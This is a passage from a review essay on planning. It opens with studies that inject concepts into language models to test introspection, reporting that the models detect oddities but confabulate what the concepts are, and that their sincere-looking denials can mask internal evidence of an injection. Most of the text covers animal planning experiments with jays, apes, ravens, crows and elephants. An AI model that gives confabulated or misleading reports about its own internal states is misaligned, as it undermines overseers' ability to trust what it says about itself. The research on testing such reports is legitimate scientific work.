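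When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, common things, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should at least have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something is odd but not what it is, and then make up the rest. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, the models named the concept correctly much less often. This suggests that the models often got the concept right only because the injection was still making them more likely to say it.

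*Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids that problem by never letting a model write while an injection is active, and still reports that models can detect earlier ones. A denial that looks sincere may also come from a model that contains evidence of an injection. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials where their models denied any injection, and read off which answer each layer favoured. In the middle layers, the ratio of yes to no was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and the later layers then suppressed it.

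### What a report can support

Ericsson and Simon proposed treating what people say as data for a theory to explain, like reaction times or eye movements. Planning can lead an agent to say "I planned it", but so can a person's theory about how people generally behave, a person's wish to please, or text that a language model has learned to imitate. The claim is evidence of planning when these other causes would probably have led the agent to say something else. General claims seldom meet this standard, but a detailed plan often does if the agent states it beforehand and revises it when conditions change.

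Researchers can also try to train a model to report on itself more accurately. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa gave a language model a small amount of extra training in reporting injected concepts. It then detected up to 95.5% of injections and correctly named 71.2% of concepts it had not met in that training, with no false alarms. The researchers could check these reports because they knew which concepts they had injected. But a model that reports injected concepts well might still wrongly say that it carries the 1 when it adds 36 and 59. Researchers would need to test its reports about plans separately before relying on them.

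## Scrub-jays that store food for the next morning

Jays belong to the crow family, the corvids, and many corvids hide food in cracks or loose soil and recover it hours, days or months later. A Clark's nutcracker, for example, may hide a seed in October and eat it nine months later. The bird can't tell us why it hid the seed, and the behavior alone doesn't show that it was planning for the winter.

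According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, named after the psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler, only humans can act for a need they don't have at the moment. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, takes it to imply that animals can't make plans for the future. But even if the hypothesis is right, animals could still plan in the sense used here. A thirsty rat that predicts where it will find water, and turns that way, is acting for a need it already has. A person who buys bread for breakfast after a large dinner is acting for a future need, which no rat or jay can do if the hypothesis is right.

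Storing food doesn't refute the hypothesis, because an animal can prepare for the future without foreseeing it. Some German populations of black-capped warblers fly to Africa for the winter and others to Britain, and young birds that hatch in captivity head in the same direction as their parents. Jays also seem to have an inborn urge to store, since they hide stones when they have no suitable food. What they store depends partly on their present appetite. After a meal of powdered peanuts, a jay stores less food overall, and especially fewer peanuts.

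Jays can apparently predict what they will find in the next few minutes. The psychologists Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested this in 1999 by devaluing a food, as in the cheese maze. Jays hid three peanuts and three pieces of dog kibble in each of two trays. Later that day they recovered the peanuts from the first tray and the kibble from the second, leaving kibble in the first and peanuts in the second. The experimenters then emptied both trays out of the birds' sight, fed the birds one of the foods, say kibble, and watched where they searched. The birds had handled peanuts six times at the first tray (hiding three and recovering three) but only three times at the second. A bird guided by how often it had handled peanuts at each tray would have searched the first. The jays mostly searched the second, where there should still have been peanuts. But they wanted peanuts at the time,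 so the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis could still be true.

### Two compartments, one without breakfast

In 2007, Raby, Clayton and colleagues tested whether western scrub-jays, now called California scrub-jays, would store food for the next morning. They used eight birds, according to Live Science's *Birds, Like Humans, Can Plan Ahead*. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure, which took six days. Each morning a jay had access to one of two compartments, alternating from day to day. One always had food for the first two hours and the other never did. For the rest of the day the jay could eat freely. By the end it had eaten breakfast three times in one compartment and gone hungry three times in the other, and had never stored food in either.

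On the sixth evening, the researchers gave each bird whole pine nuts, which it could hide, and access to both compartments. The jays put most of the nuts in the "no breakfast" compartment's tray, according to Mongabay's *Birds plan for the future* (2007).

In a second experiment, the jays had breakfast in both compartments, but always peanuts in one and kibble in the other. When they could later store both foods, they preferred to put each food in the compartment where they had eaten the other. They would then have had both foods for breakfast in whichever compartment they woke up in.

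Each experiment had only one evening of storing. This provided little data, but it meant that no jay had ever recovered a nut from the hungry compartment, so reward could not have taught the birds to store nuts there. An attraction to places where they had eaten would have led them to the other compartment. Raby and colleagues concluded that jays can spontaneously plan for tomorrow without reference to what they want at the time.

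### Wanting one food now and another later

Others still disputed how far the jays acted independently of their present appetite. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton addressed this in another 2007 study by using specific satiety, which means that an animal that has eaten plenty of one food wants less of it but still wants others.

Suppose a scrub-jay fills up on pine nuts and can then store pine nuts and kibble. It now wants kibble, but it will fill up on kibble before it gets its stores back, and then it will want pine nuts. It should store kibble if its present appetite controls what it stores, and pine nuts if it anticipates its later appetite. Correia and colleagues compared birds in this position with birds whose appetite was the same at both times, and reported that the jays stored for the later need.

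Cheke and Clayton (2011), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires*, extended the idea to two future needs at once. Their Eurasian jays stored food in two trays, which they would get back at different times after different meals, so the best food to store was different for each tray. Cheke and Clayton report that the birds stored the appropriate food for each need, even though this conflicted with their current appetite.

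Suddendorf and Corballis, who had argued that mental time travel is unique to humans, rejected the scrub-jay result. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, they objected that the birds had not preferred to store the food that would become more desirable. Two groups of birds can differ in what they store without showing such a preference, for instance if one group simply stores less of the food it won't want.

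It is also unclear whether jays take account of when they will recover their food. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, scrub-jays stored food in trays that they would get back after delays ranging from 7 minutes to 49 hours, and showed no preference for the trays they would get back sooner. They may not have cared about the delay, or may not have represented it at all. A bird that doesn't represent delays could still expect to be hungry in a certain compartment, but it could hardly be storing food specifically for tomorrow.

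### Storing well without foresight

Two other explanations don't require the bird to predict anything when it stores food. The first is the mnemonic association hypothesis, in which the bird learns when it recovers its food. A jay that digs up a nut it badly wants remembers hiding it there, and this memory makes it more likely to hide the same food in the same place again.

In an experiment by de Kort and colleagues, jays stored worms in tray A because a plastic cover blocked tray B. The next day the experimenter uncovered B, having moved some of the birds' worms there from A. After two such rounds, the birds could store in either tray. Those whose worms had been moved preferred B, and the others preferred A. The first group might have predicted where they would find worms, but they might also have lost the habit of storing in A because they had stopped finding worms there.

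The satiety experiments have the same weakness. The jays stored and recovered food more than once, so from the second round on they could have repeated whatever had worked in the first. But this cannot explain Raby's results, because those birds had nothing to recover before the test.

The second explanation, suggested by the psychologist Sara Shettleworth, is that jays may tend to store a food in places where they have not found it before. Amodio and colleagues call this the compensatory caching hypothesis. A jay with this tendency would put pine nuts in the compartment without breakfast, and kibble in the compartment with peanuts, because those foods had been missing there. It would need to remember where the foods had been, but not to expect anything about the next morning.

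Evolution might have favoured a tendency to spread each kind of food widely, because a thief that raids only one kind would then find it harder to take everything. American crows at walnut trees carry the nuts away before hiding them, sometimes as far as 2 km, and researchers never saw them hide any close to the trees. This is weaker support, since the crows may have been avoiding the trees for another reason, such as the competitors that the nuts attract.

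Learning at recovery and compensatory caching can together explain all the earlier caching results, but neither can alone. The two mechanisms are compatible, and a jay might well have both, although some people will object that planning would explain the results by itself.

Raby's experiments can't decide between planning and compensation because both predict the same behaviour. This follows from the rule for updating odds:

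odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if jays plan ÷ chance of the result if they compensate)

If both mechanisms would lead eight jays in ten to favour the hungry compartment, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Testing a hundred more jays in the same way would make us more certain of the preference but wouldn't help explain it. A useful experiment needs a situation in which a planner and a compensator would act differently.

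### Three compartments and two breakfasts

Amodio and colleagues designed such a situation for Eurasian jays. They started with nine birds and used three compartments, A, B and C, which opened off a middle one. On nine consecutive mornings, a jay spent 15 minutes with access to one compartment, in the order A, B, C, A, B, C and so on. Its breakfast alternated between peanuts and macadamia nuts, both in powdered form so that it could not hide any. Because the compartments changed on a three-day cycle and the foods on a two-day cycle, every compartment had both foods, but one of them more often. For a bird that started with peanuts in A, the schedule worked out like this:

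| Compartment | Breakfasts so far | Next breakfast there | A planner stores | A compensator stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | peanuts, macadamia, peanuts | macadamia, day 10 | peanuts | macadamia |
| B | macadamia, peanuts, macadamia | peanuts, day 11 | macadamia | peanuts |
| C | peanuts, macadamia, peanuts | macadamia, day 12 | peanuts | macadamia |

In each compartment, the next food due was the one that had been scarcer there. A compensator should therefore store that food, while a planner should store the other one. A planner that considered only the next morning would store peanuts in A and ignore B and C. The test took place about three hours after the ninth breakfast. The jay found 25 peanuts and 25 macadamia halves in the middle compartment and a tray of sand-filled pots in each of the others. It had 15 minutes to eat or hide the nuts.

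Only six of the nine birds reached the test, because two had not eaten both foods in a preliminary trial and another had become agitated. The six stored 62 items in total, but one bird, Caracas, stored 28 of them, all peanuts, and another stored nothing.

The researchers compared 13 statistical models of where the birds might put their food. Some represented one of the two hypotheses, and others allowed the birds, foods or compartments to differ. They used a Bayesian comparison, which calculates how probable the observed stores are under each model, averaged over the possible values of the model's unknown quantities, and then divides a total probability of 1 among the models. The best model, with a probability of 0.997, was one in which birds had different favourite foods but treated the compartments alike. The best version of the planning hypothesis had a probability of 0.0014, and the best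 version of the compensatory hypothesis had 0.00001. One bird, Lisbon, put all seven of its items where a planner would, and without its data the compensatory hypothesis ranked above the planning one.

The task might have been too demanding, so in 2018 the researchers ran an easier, preregistered version. Each jay found either its preferred food or an empty bowl, again on a two-day cycle. Six birds completed the test, including five from the first one, and they stored 80 items. The model in which birds use all three compartments equally scored 0.72, the compensatory hypothesis 0.16 and the planning hypothesis 0.002.

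In this second test, for example, Caracas hid 22 nuts, dividing them 8, 7 and 7 among the three compartments. If a jay is equally likely to use each compartment, the probability of that exact division is about 3.5%. If it might favour any compartment to any degree, there are 276 possible divisions, all equally likely in advance, and the probability is about 0.4%. Caracas's division is therefore evidence for equal use, by nearly ten to one. Lisbon divided eight nuts 7, 1 and 0, which is evidence against equal use by about 18 to one. With so few birds, one individual can considerably change the overall result.

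The second experiment is stronger evidence against planning than against compensation. The results favored an even spread over planning by 360 to 1, but over compensation by only 4.5 to 1. The larger figure applies only to planning in which a jay works out both cycles and stores food accordingly. A jay that had not learned the schedule would also spread its food evenly, whether or not it could plan, and the experiment had no separate check that the birds had learned it.

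There are several reasons to suspect that the Eurasian jays hadn't learned the schedule. Raby's scrub-jays spent two hours in a compartment each morning and always found the same conditions there, whereas the Eurasian jays had 15-minute visits to compartments where the food kept changing. Wild jays probably seldom encounter places where nuts come and go every few days. The Eurasian jays also lived in a group and could see other birds using the same compartments. But supporters of the two hypotheses haven't stated any limit on how complicated a schedule jays can follow, so anyone who defends the planning hypothesis by saying that the task was too hard should say in advance what jays can manage.

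Amodio and colleagues didn't test scrub-jays, so they didn't show that Raby's result was wrong. They think their own results are inconsistent only with very large effects of planning or compensation in this design, and they recommend repeating both studies.

### Simulated jays

In *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) simulated jays that learn by association and have a good memory, and put them through 28 published experiments. Clayton had worked on the original scrub-jay experiments, so the study partly tested her own earlier interpretation.

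In their main model, each combination of food and place has a weight between 0 and 1. The higher the weight, the more likely the bird is to store that food there. When the bird recovers fresh food the weight rises, and when the food has spoiled or disappeared it falls, much as the mnemonic association hypothesis would have it. The weight also rises while the bird is in a place and hungry for that food, which produces compensatory caching:

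new weight = 1 − (1 − old weight) × e^(−t/τ)

Here *t* is the time the bird spends hungry and τ is a constant that sets how slowly it learns, between 100 and 500 minutes in the model. Suppose τ is 300 minutes and the weight for pine nuts starts at 0.2 in both of Raby's compartments. Three hungry mornings of two hours each raise the weight in one compartment to 0.46, then 0.64, then 0.76, while the weight in the compartment with breakfast stays close to 0.2. On the sixth evening, this bird puts most of its nuts where it went hungry, although it has no representation of the next morning. The rule can also explain the second experiment, because a jay full of peanuts is still hungry for kibble, so the weight for kibble rises in the compartment with peanuts.

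By the same numbers, Amodio's visits may have been too short to reveal compensation. One 15-minute visit without food would raise the weight from 0.2 to only 0.24, and two would raise it to 0.28. If real Eurasian jays learn at close to this rate, six birds were unlikely to show the difference.

Brea and colleagues also built a model that plans. It records the trays it has seen, what it found in them and how hungry it was. When it has food to store, it looks for past moments that resemble the present, replays what happened next, and uses the results to decide where to store the food. This model performed no better than the main model. The main model reproduced the key statistical results about half the time when the groups of simulated jays were the same size as the real ones, and 85% to 90% of the time with ten times as many birds. When the researchers stopped its weights from changing, performance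 fell only on the experiments that were supposed to show planning.

Brea and colleagues conclude that the 28 experiments don't require mental time travel. This seems right, but real jays may still have it. The researchers adjusted the models separately for each experiment, and found that no single setting could capture how much the experiments differed. A model with that freedom can fit the results even if it misdescribes how jays think. They also built only one of many possible planning models. Since the two models fit the existing data about equally well, the researchers proposed a new experiment that they expect to distinguish them with a moderate number of birds.

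### Canada jays and the present state of the dispute

In *No evidence for future planning in Canada jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Martin, Martin and colleagues (2021) used a procedure like Raby's with another species that stores food. The Canada jays stored food in a place where it had usually been available, the opposite of what the scrub-jays did. This result counts against both main explanations, planning and compensation, because each predicts that a jay will favour the place where food was lacking. An attraction to places where the bird has eaten would fit the result better. Martin and colleagues suggest reconsidering whether food storing in jays involves complex cognition.

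Brea and colleagues reply that six Canada jays may have been too few, since even their simulated birds often failed to produce a significant result in such small groups. A small sample could explain why no preference appeared, but it explains a preference in the opposite direction less convincingly. The two species may differ. To find out, researchers would need to repeat Raby's experiment with more scrub-jays and test Canada jays under the same conditions.

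Some newer work examines the memory that a planning jay would need. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding* (2024) reports that jays can remember details of an event that they had no reason to memorise at the time. *Remembering the “when”* (2026) describes artificial memory systems that track when a simulated bird stored food, over about 20,000 acts of storing at 1,000 sites. Such a memory would help a jay to plan, but a jay that learns from what it finds when it recovers its food must also remember what it hid, where and when. Evidence of the memory therefore does little to show whether a jay is planning or learning at recovery.

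Recent reviews have not settled the matter. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) still treats the satiety experiments as a sign that Eurasian jays can plan for needs that conflict with their present ones, though what the birds learned when recovering their food could also explain the results. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, call the evidence for future planning in animals highly controversial. They think the strongest evidence comes from corvids, but part of it is a test in which New Caledonian crows chose tools for later use.

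## Apes, ravens and crows that choose a tool for later

Jays evolved to hide food, so a jay that hides it in a sensible place may be following a specialised instinct. Some researchers therefore prefer tasks that an animal's ancestors probably never faced, such as choosing a tool now for an apparatus that won't be available until tomorrow. Most of these tasks are based on a story told by Endel Tulving, the psychologist who connected imagining the future with remembering the past.

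*What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning* (Martin-Ordas, 2020) retells the story behind Tulving's spoon test. A girl dreams that she is at a party where the guests are served chocolate pudding, but she can't eat any because she has no spoon. The next night, she falls asleep holding one. She doesn't need a spoon in bed, so she must have brought it for the party. Tulving wanted a test that didn't depend on language, and the girl's plan can be inferred from what she does. In a spoon test, a researcher shows the subject a problem in one place, then later offers several objects in another place, one of which would solve it. Four-year-olds who have seen a locked box in one room typically pick out the key in another, but three-year-olds don't.

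The two-room layout predates the story. Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, trace it to Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees in the early twentieth century. His chimpanzees prepared for things they were about to do, but they could always see the food while preparing. He suggested putting the food in one room and the means of getting it in another.

### Bonobos and orangutans

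Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call gave great apes a spoon test in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). According to Scientific American, they first taught five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get a fruit treat out of an apparatus. Then they blocked the apparatus and let the apes choose from a set of tools. Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* reports that two of the tools were suitable and six were not. The ape then had to leave, and the experimenters cleared away the tools it left behind. An hour later, it could return and use any tool it had taken and brought back.

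Science News' *Mental Leap* describes three bonobos and three orangutans that had 16 trials each. On average they solved the task seven times, but one ape solved it 15 times and another only twice. An ape choosing one tool at random would have picked a suitable one about four times. The best bonobo and the best orangutan then took a harder version with a 14-hour overnight wait, and brought the right tool about half the time. In a third experiment, apes succeeded even though they couldn't see the apparatus while choosing.

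The orangutan that most impressed Mulcahy came back with the wrong tool and reshaped it until it worked. This was clever, but the orangutan had the apparatus in front of it again by then, so it may have worked out the solution on the spot.

### Ravens that use stones and barter

Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) taught hand-raised ravens to do both. The birds learned to use a stone to open a box of food and to give a human a particular token in exchange for food. They also handled other objects that turned out to be useless. Five ravens took part, four in each task, because one was afraid of the box and another had no training in bartering.

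Before the first test with the stone, a raven saw the box with food in it but had no stone. The researchers took the box away. An hour later, in a different place, they let the bird take one object from a tray holding the stone and three useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes later. The bartering test was similar, except that the person holding the tray had never bartered with the birds, and in each trial of the first experiment the researchers offered three trays, one after another.

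In two of the four experiments, the tray also held a piece of food that the raven could eat at once. This food was a poorer reward than the one the raven could get later with the stone or token, but the ravens took it every time the tray had no stone or token.

| Experiment | Delay before use | Food on the tray | Took the stone | Took the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | no | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
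| 2 | 17 hours | no | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 3 | 15 minutes | yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 4 | almost none | yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

A bird choosing at random would be right a quarter of the time in the first two experiments and a fifth of the time in the others. The ravens usually later used what they had taken. After the 17-hour wait, they got their reward with the stone in 89% of trials and with the token in 96%. One raven found a way to open the box without a stone, so the researchers dropped her from the remaining stone tests.

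### The most rewarded object on the tray

Before the first test, each raven had used the stone to get food several times and had got none with the other objects. A raven could have taken the stone just because it liked the stone best, without thinking about the box. The long delays don't help rule this out, because the raven chooses before the delay starts. It must then keep the stone until the box comes back, but an animal might well keep an object it values.

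There is evidence that children can pass spoon tests without planning, by choosing the object they value. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, describe a 2018 study by Dickerson and colleagues in which children saw a particular problem and then chose between two objects. The children valued both objects highly, but only one would solve the problem. Children under five chose at random, although they clearly remembered which problem they had seen. In an ordinary spoon test, where only one of the objects is valuable, the same children might have looked like planners.

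### Simulating the ravens and apes

The zoologist Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, put simulated animals through both studies to see how far the value of the objects could explain the results. His animals learn only by association, and they store two kinds of number. One, *v*, is the value of an action in response to something the animal perceives, such as taking the stone when it sees the stone. The other, *w*, is the value that a thing acquires from what tends to follow it. After each step, both numbers move towards the value of whatever came next:

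change in *v* = α × (*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

change in *w* = α × (*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u*′ is the inborn value of what came next (6 for good food, 2 for poor food and 0 for a stone or a box), *w*′ is its learned value, and α is the learning rate, which Lind set at 0.2.

The second rule lets value pass back along a chain of events. A raven in training sees the stone, takes it, comes to the box, uses the stone and gets food. Suppose that *v* starts at 1, as in Lind's simulations, and *w* at 0. On the first trial, using the stone leads to food, so the box acquires a value of 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. Taking the stone led only to the box, which was still worthless at that moment, so the value of taking the stone falls from 1 to 0.8. On the second trial, taking the stone leads to a box worth 1.2, and its value begins to rise. It reaches about 3.1 after eight trials and almost 6 after 35. By then, taking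 the stone is worth nearly as much to the bird as food, although it has never been the last step before food. (These sums leave out a small cost that Lind charged for each action.)

A rabbit that has often heard a click just before food will learn to do things that produce only the click. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and animal trainers rely on it.

The simulated animal then chooses at random, but with better chances for actions of higher value. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to *e*^*v*. Kabadayi and Osvath's ravens had eight training trials with the stone, according to Lind, and he assumed that they had also found each useless object unrewarding five times. That lowers the value of taking such an object from 1 to 0.33. With three of them on the tray, the probability of taking the stone is

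*e*^3.15 ÷ (*e*^3.15 + 3 × *e*^0.33) ≈ 0.85

if the bird must take something. For the token, which had 35 training trials, it is 0.99. The bird would choose this well on the very first test, knowing nothing of what would happen 15 minutes later.

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study, using the same settings throughout, and gave them roughly the same training and test trials as the real animals had. During a delay, a simulated animal perceives only its surroundings and the values it has learned don't fade, so a 17-hour wait is no harder for it than a 15-minute one. He thinks this is realistic, since an animal doesn't forget overnight what it has learned to do with an object.

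Like the real ravens, the simulated ravens did well in experiment 1, worse in experiment 3 and almost perfectly in experiment 4. They matched the real birds closely with tokens, though the real birds' performance dropped more in experiment 3. They did worse than the real birds with the stone, which Lind attributes to the real ravens' rich experience of objects and people. The apes were less successful than the ravens both in the simulations and in reality. The apes had received no training with the useless objects, and fewer trials with their tools than the ravens had with tokens.

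When Lind removed *w* from the model, an action could gain value only from an immediate reward. The simulated animals then never learned to prefer the stone, and they took the poor food when it was there. A critic who explained these experiments by this simpler kind of learning alone, rather than by planning, would therefore have been wrong.

### Replies from those who think the animals planned

Kabadayi and Osvath emphasize the first trials, when a bird had not yet had any chance to learn from the test. With four birds in each of two tasks, there were eight first trials. The birds took the right object in all eight and then used it successfully in six. If they had chosen at random, their chance of taking the right object every time would have been 1 in 65,536. For birds with the values calculated above, the chance is about one half (0.85^4 × 0.99^4). Lind's simulated birds made more mistakes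 with the stone, so the true figure for his model is lower, but still far higher than for random choice. The first trials show that the ravens had learned something before the test, which both sides accept.

The effect of delay looks like better evidence, but the ravens may also have valued the object more when it led to food more reliably. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that ravens that valued the object only for itself would have taken it equally often whatever the delay. The ravens took it about three-quarters of the time when they had to wait 15 minutes and every time when they could use it straight away. Lind points out that in the first three experiments, a raven got food only every second time it chose the object, because it couldn't use the object after the first choice and had to wait. In experiment 4, every correct choice could lead to food at once. His simulated birds showed the same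 improvement without representing time. Experiment 4 also came last, so the ravens had had more practice.

Dufour and Sterck trained chimpanzees to exchange a token for food, but the animals didn't collect the token when the exchange was an hour away. Osvath and Persson also take this as a sign that apes don't blindly collect whatever has brought them the most rewards. They then ran a similar experiment with two chimpanzees and two orangutans, and these apes did save the token. Their result supports the idea that apes can prepare for an exchange, but it weakens the argument from the earlier failure, which may have had more to do with those chimpanzees or that set-up than with how apes value objects.

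Mulcahy and Call had tried to deal with the problem in advance. In their last experiment, new apes got a reward for coming back with the right tool but didn't have to use it. They brought it in only 2 of 16 trials, far less often than the apes that had a use for it. Lind's simulation matched this result worst of all, because his simulated apes brought the tool too often. He replies that the connection between tool and reward was less clear to the apes in this experiment, and that some of them never attempted the task. He could also have improved the match by raising the penalty for carrying the tool, but he would have been adjusting the simulation after seeing the result. I think this experiment is a small point in favor of the defenders.

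Part of the dispute is about what "planning" means. Lind quotes a reply in which Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as deciding about futures beyond what one can currently sense, in areas where one has no inborn predisposition. Lind's simulated ravens meet that definition, but they don't plan in the sense used here because they never predict the outcome of an action. Lind says that his model cannot simulate different outcomes.

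A simple model can fit the data even if the animals used a different process. Lind rightly concludes only that nobody can rule out associative learning as the explanation for both studies. He compared broad trends, and he says exact comparisons are difficult because nobody knows what values the real animals started with. He also didn't simulate a planner, and one that sometimes forgets or can't resist food might fit just as well. Still, his simulation weakens the experiments as evidence of planning, because defenders of the planning explanation can no longer say that no known kind of associative learning would produce these results.

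### Crows that had to match the tool to the task

Experimenters can address the objection that one object on the tray is worth more than the rest by offering several valuable tools and changing which one the animal will need. Boeckle and colleagues did this with New Caledonian crows, using a design they registered in advance. Their team included Clayton and Suddendorf, who had disagreed about the scrub-jays.

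The crows first learned to use three tools, each with its own apparatus. They got meat by using a stick to take it out of a tube, a stone to knock down a platform, or a hook to drop into a dispenser. Next, they learned the order of events, using only the tube. A crow saw the tube with meat inside for one minute and then moved to the next compartment, where it could no longer see the tube. Five minutes later, it could choose the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a small piece of apple. After another ten minutes, it could return to the tube with whatever it had chosen. On some trials, the researchers put the apple in the tube and the meat among the choices, so the best option was to take the meat and ignore the tube.

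In the test, the crow saw either the platform or the dispenser instead. It needed the stone on some trials and the hook on others, and neither could replace the other. The stick, which had brought it the most food in the preceding trials, was always wrong. A crow that chose by each object's overall value, as Lind's ravens do, would have kept taking the stick.

Nine crows started the training, and four reached the test, which had ten trials. Neptune chose correctly nine times, Triton and Uranus seven times each, and Saturn three times. A crow choosing at random among the five objects would average two correct choices. The crows never took the ball or the apple, so they may have been choosing among only three objects, but Neptune, Triton and Uranus were still above chance when Boeckle and colleagues allowed for this.

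These results rule out a fixed preference for one tool, at least in three of the crows, but not a more specific association. Each crow had learned in training that the stone goes with the platform and the hook with the dispenser. If it still had the platform in mind five minutes after seeing it, that memory could have prompted it to take the stone, even if it didn't expect the platform to be there later. Boeckle and colleagues think associative learning is unlikely, partly because of the time gaps and the unfamiliar combinations, but they admit that they can't completely rule it out. They suggest visibly removing or destroying the apparatus before the crow chooses. A crow that expects to use the stone should then lose interest in it.

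### Elephants at a forked tube

Planning sometimes means preparing for more than one possible future. In *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) tested this with a task that involved no choice of tools. They dropped a piece of apple or sugar cane into the top of a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. The food could come out of either opening at the bottom, so an elephant that covered only one would miss it half the time. In earlier studies with a similar tube, four-year-old children covered both openings with their hands from the first trial, while two-year-olds and great apes mostly covered one.

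Twelve elephants in Thailand, aged 4 to 58, had about 180 trials each on their own and about as many in pairs, though one pair had more. Eight of them covered both openings at least once, by putting the tip of the trunk in one opening and curling the rest under the other. Only Nammei, a 16-year-old female, did it regularly, and she first did so after 205 trials. In her 192 trials alone from then on, she covered both openings 89 times and caught the food 61.5% of the time.

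A child who covers both openings at once has probably understood that the food might come out of either. Nammei had plenty of time to discover by trial and error that one trunk position got her more food. She already tended to curl her trunk, and the first time she covered both openings, she was standing to the right of the tube with a partner beside her. She may just have put the tip of her trunk in a different opening from usual, which brought the curl under the other one. Hope and colleagues also favour trial and error, although they don't rule out some understanding.

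The other elephants' failure is also hard to interpret. When Nammei covered both openings and the food fell into the curl of her trunk, she caught it less than half the time. If she always caught it at the tip, covering both openings would have brought her about nine pieces of food in twelve trials, compared with six for covering one. An elephant may need up to 250 kg of food a day, so three more pieces of apple might not be worth an awkward movement. The elephants also switched openings less as the trials went on. They might have realised that they couldn't predict which side the food would fall on, or they might have settled on the opening where they thought they had been luckiest.

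In pairs, the elephants caught 60% of the food, but they covered both openings in only 35% of trials. A pair could have caught all the food by taking one opening each, but they couldn't share it, so they had a reason to compete.

### Adults who fetched the wrong tools

Researchers can avoid some of these uncertainties by giving a similar test to people, who can certainly plan. Martin-Ordas based her test on wild chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo, which bring two tools to underground termite nests, a stick to make a hole and a probe to fish out the termites. Nobody has seen them bring the stick alone. She gave people a tall transparent container with a reward in a small bucket at the bottom and strong foil over the top. They needed a pointed tool to pierce the foil and then a hook to lift out the bucket. These tools lay beside two useless strips of paper, either in the same room as the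 container or in another room. She counted people as planning both steps only if they picked exactly the pointed tool and the hook before trying anything.

With the container in view, 67% of the adults did this, compared with only 27% when the tools were in another room. All 30 adults eventually got the reward, so they had no trouble understanding the problem. They hadn't been told how many times they could choose, and it may have seemed easier to take one promising tool and see what happened. When Martin-Ordas told a new group that they could choose only once, the figures rose to 85% with the container in view and 46% without it, though a table in her paper implies that the first figure is closer to 74%.

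Almost none of the four- and five-year-old children picked the two tools in advance in either room, so visibility made no difference for them. Yet in the first experiment, every five-year-old and about two-thirds of the four-year-olds eventually got the reward.

If adults fail this often, an animal's failure is only weak evidence that it can't plan. Suppose that someone who can't plan always fails the first version with the tools in another room. People who can plan failed it 73% of the time, so one failure multiplies the odds of "can't plan" by only 1 ÷ 0.73, or about 1.4. A success would be much stronger evidence, because someone who can't plan would rarely pick exactly those two tools.

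The scoring also counted some sensible choices as failures. When adults could choose only once and the container was in another room, a third of them took three or four tools. Someone who isn't sure what a job will need and can't come back for more might take everything.

Repeated failures are more informative, especially when the animal has a strong incentive to succeed. *Instinct vs. Insight*, by Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley, describes two dolphins, Bob and Toby, that had to drop a weight into a box and then poke a stick inside within about fifteen seconds. When the researchers put the stick more than 80 feet away, the dolphins kept dropping the weight first and then racing for the stick. They never fetched the stick beforehand, and eventually gave up. But in another task, the same dolphins learned to carry several weights at once to save trips. Their failure with the stick is evidence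 that they couldn't work out that sequence, not that they never plan.

### Morgan's Canon and what can replace it

When either planning or association could explain a result, many researchers choose association. They follow Morgan's Canon, the rule against crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain its behaviour. Morgan argued for the rule from evolution. Species differ in which faculties they have developed, so nobody can assume that a dog has all of ours in a weaker form. He didn't appeal to simplicity, because he thought the simplest explanation of a dog's clever behaviour was often that it reasoned as people do, and that simplicity was a poor reason to believe this. He later added that the rule allows a higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

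Elliott Sober objects that Morgan's argument doesn't support his rule. If species vary, we shouldn't assume either that a raven can plan or that it can't. The rule is meant to correct people's habit of seeing human thoughts in animals, but Sober answers that we shouldn't correct one bias by adopting the opposite one. When the evidence fits both explanations equally well, we should conclude that we don't know which is right.

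Shared ancestry can also be a reason to explain behaviour by planning rather than by a simpler process. The primatologist Frans de Waal has argued that if people and chimpanzees solve a problem in the same way, it may be simpler to suppose that both inherited the ability from a common ancestor than that each evolved a different one. This argument is stronger for chimpanzees than for ravens, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 320 million years ago.

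Suddendorf and colleagues ask researchers to rule out "lean" explanations before accepting "rich" ones, which sounds like Morgan's Canon. Their best examples don't depend on that principle. Young squirrels, for instance, store food before their first winter, so they can't be remembering what winter is like. This is evidence that they store food by instinct.

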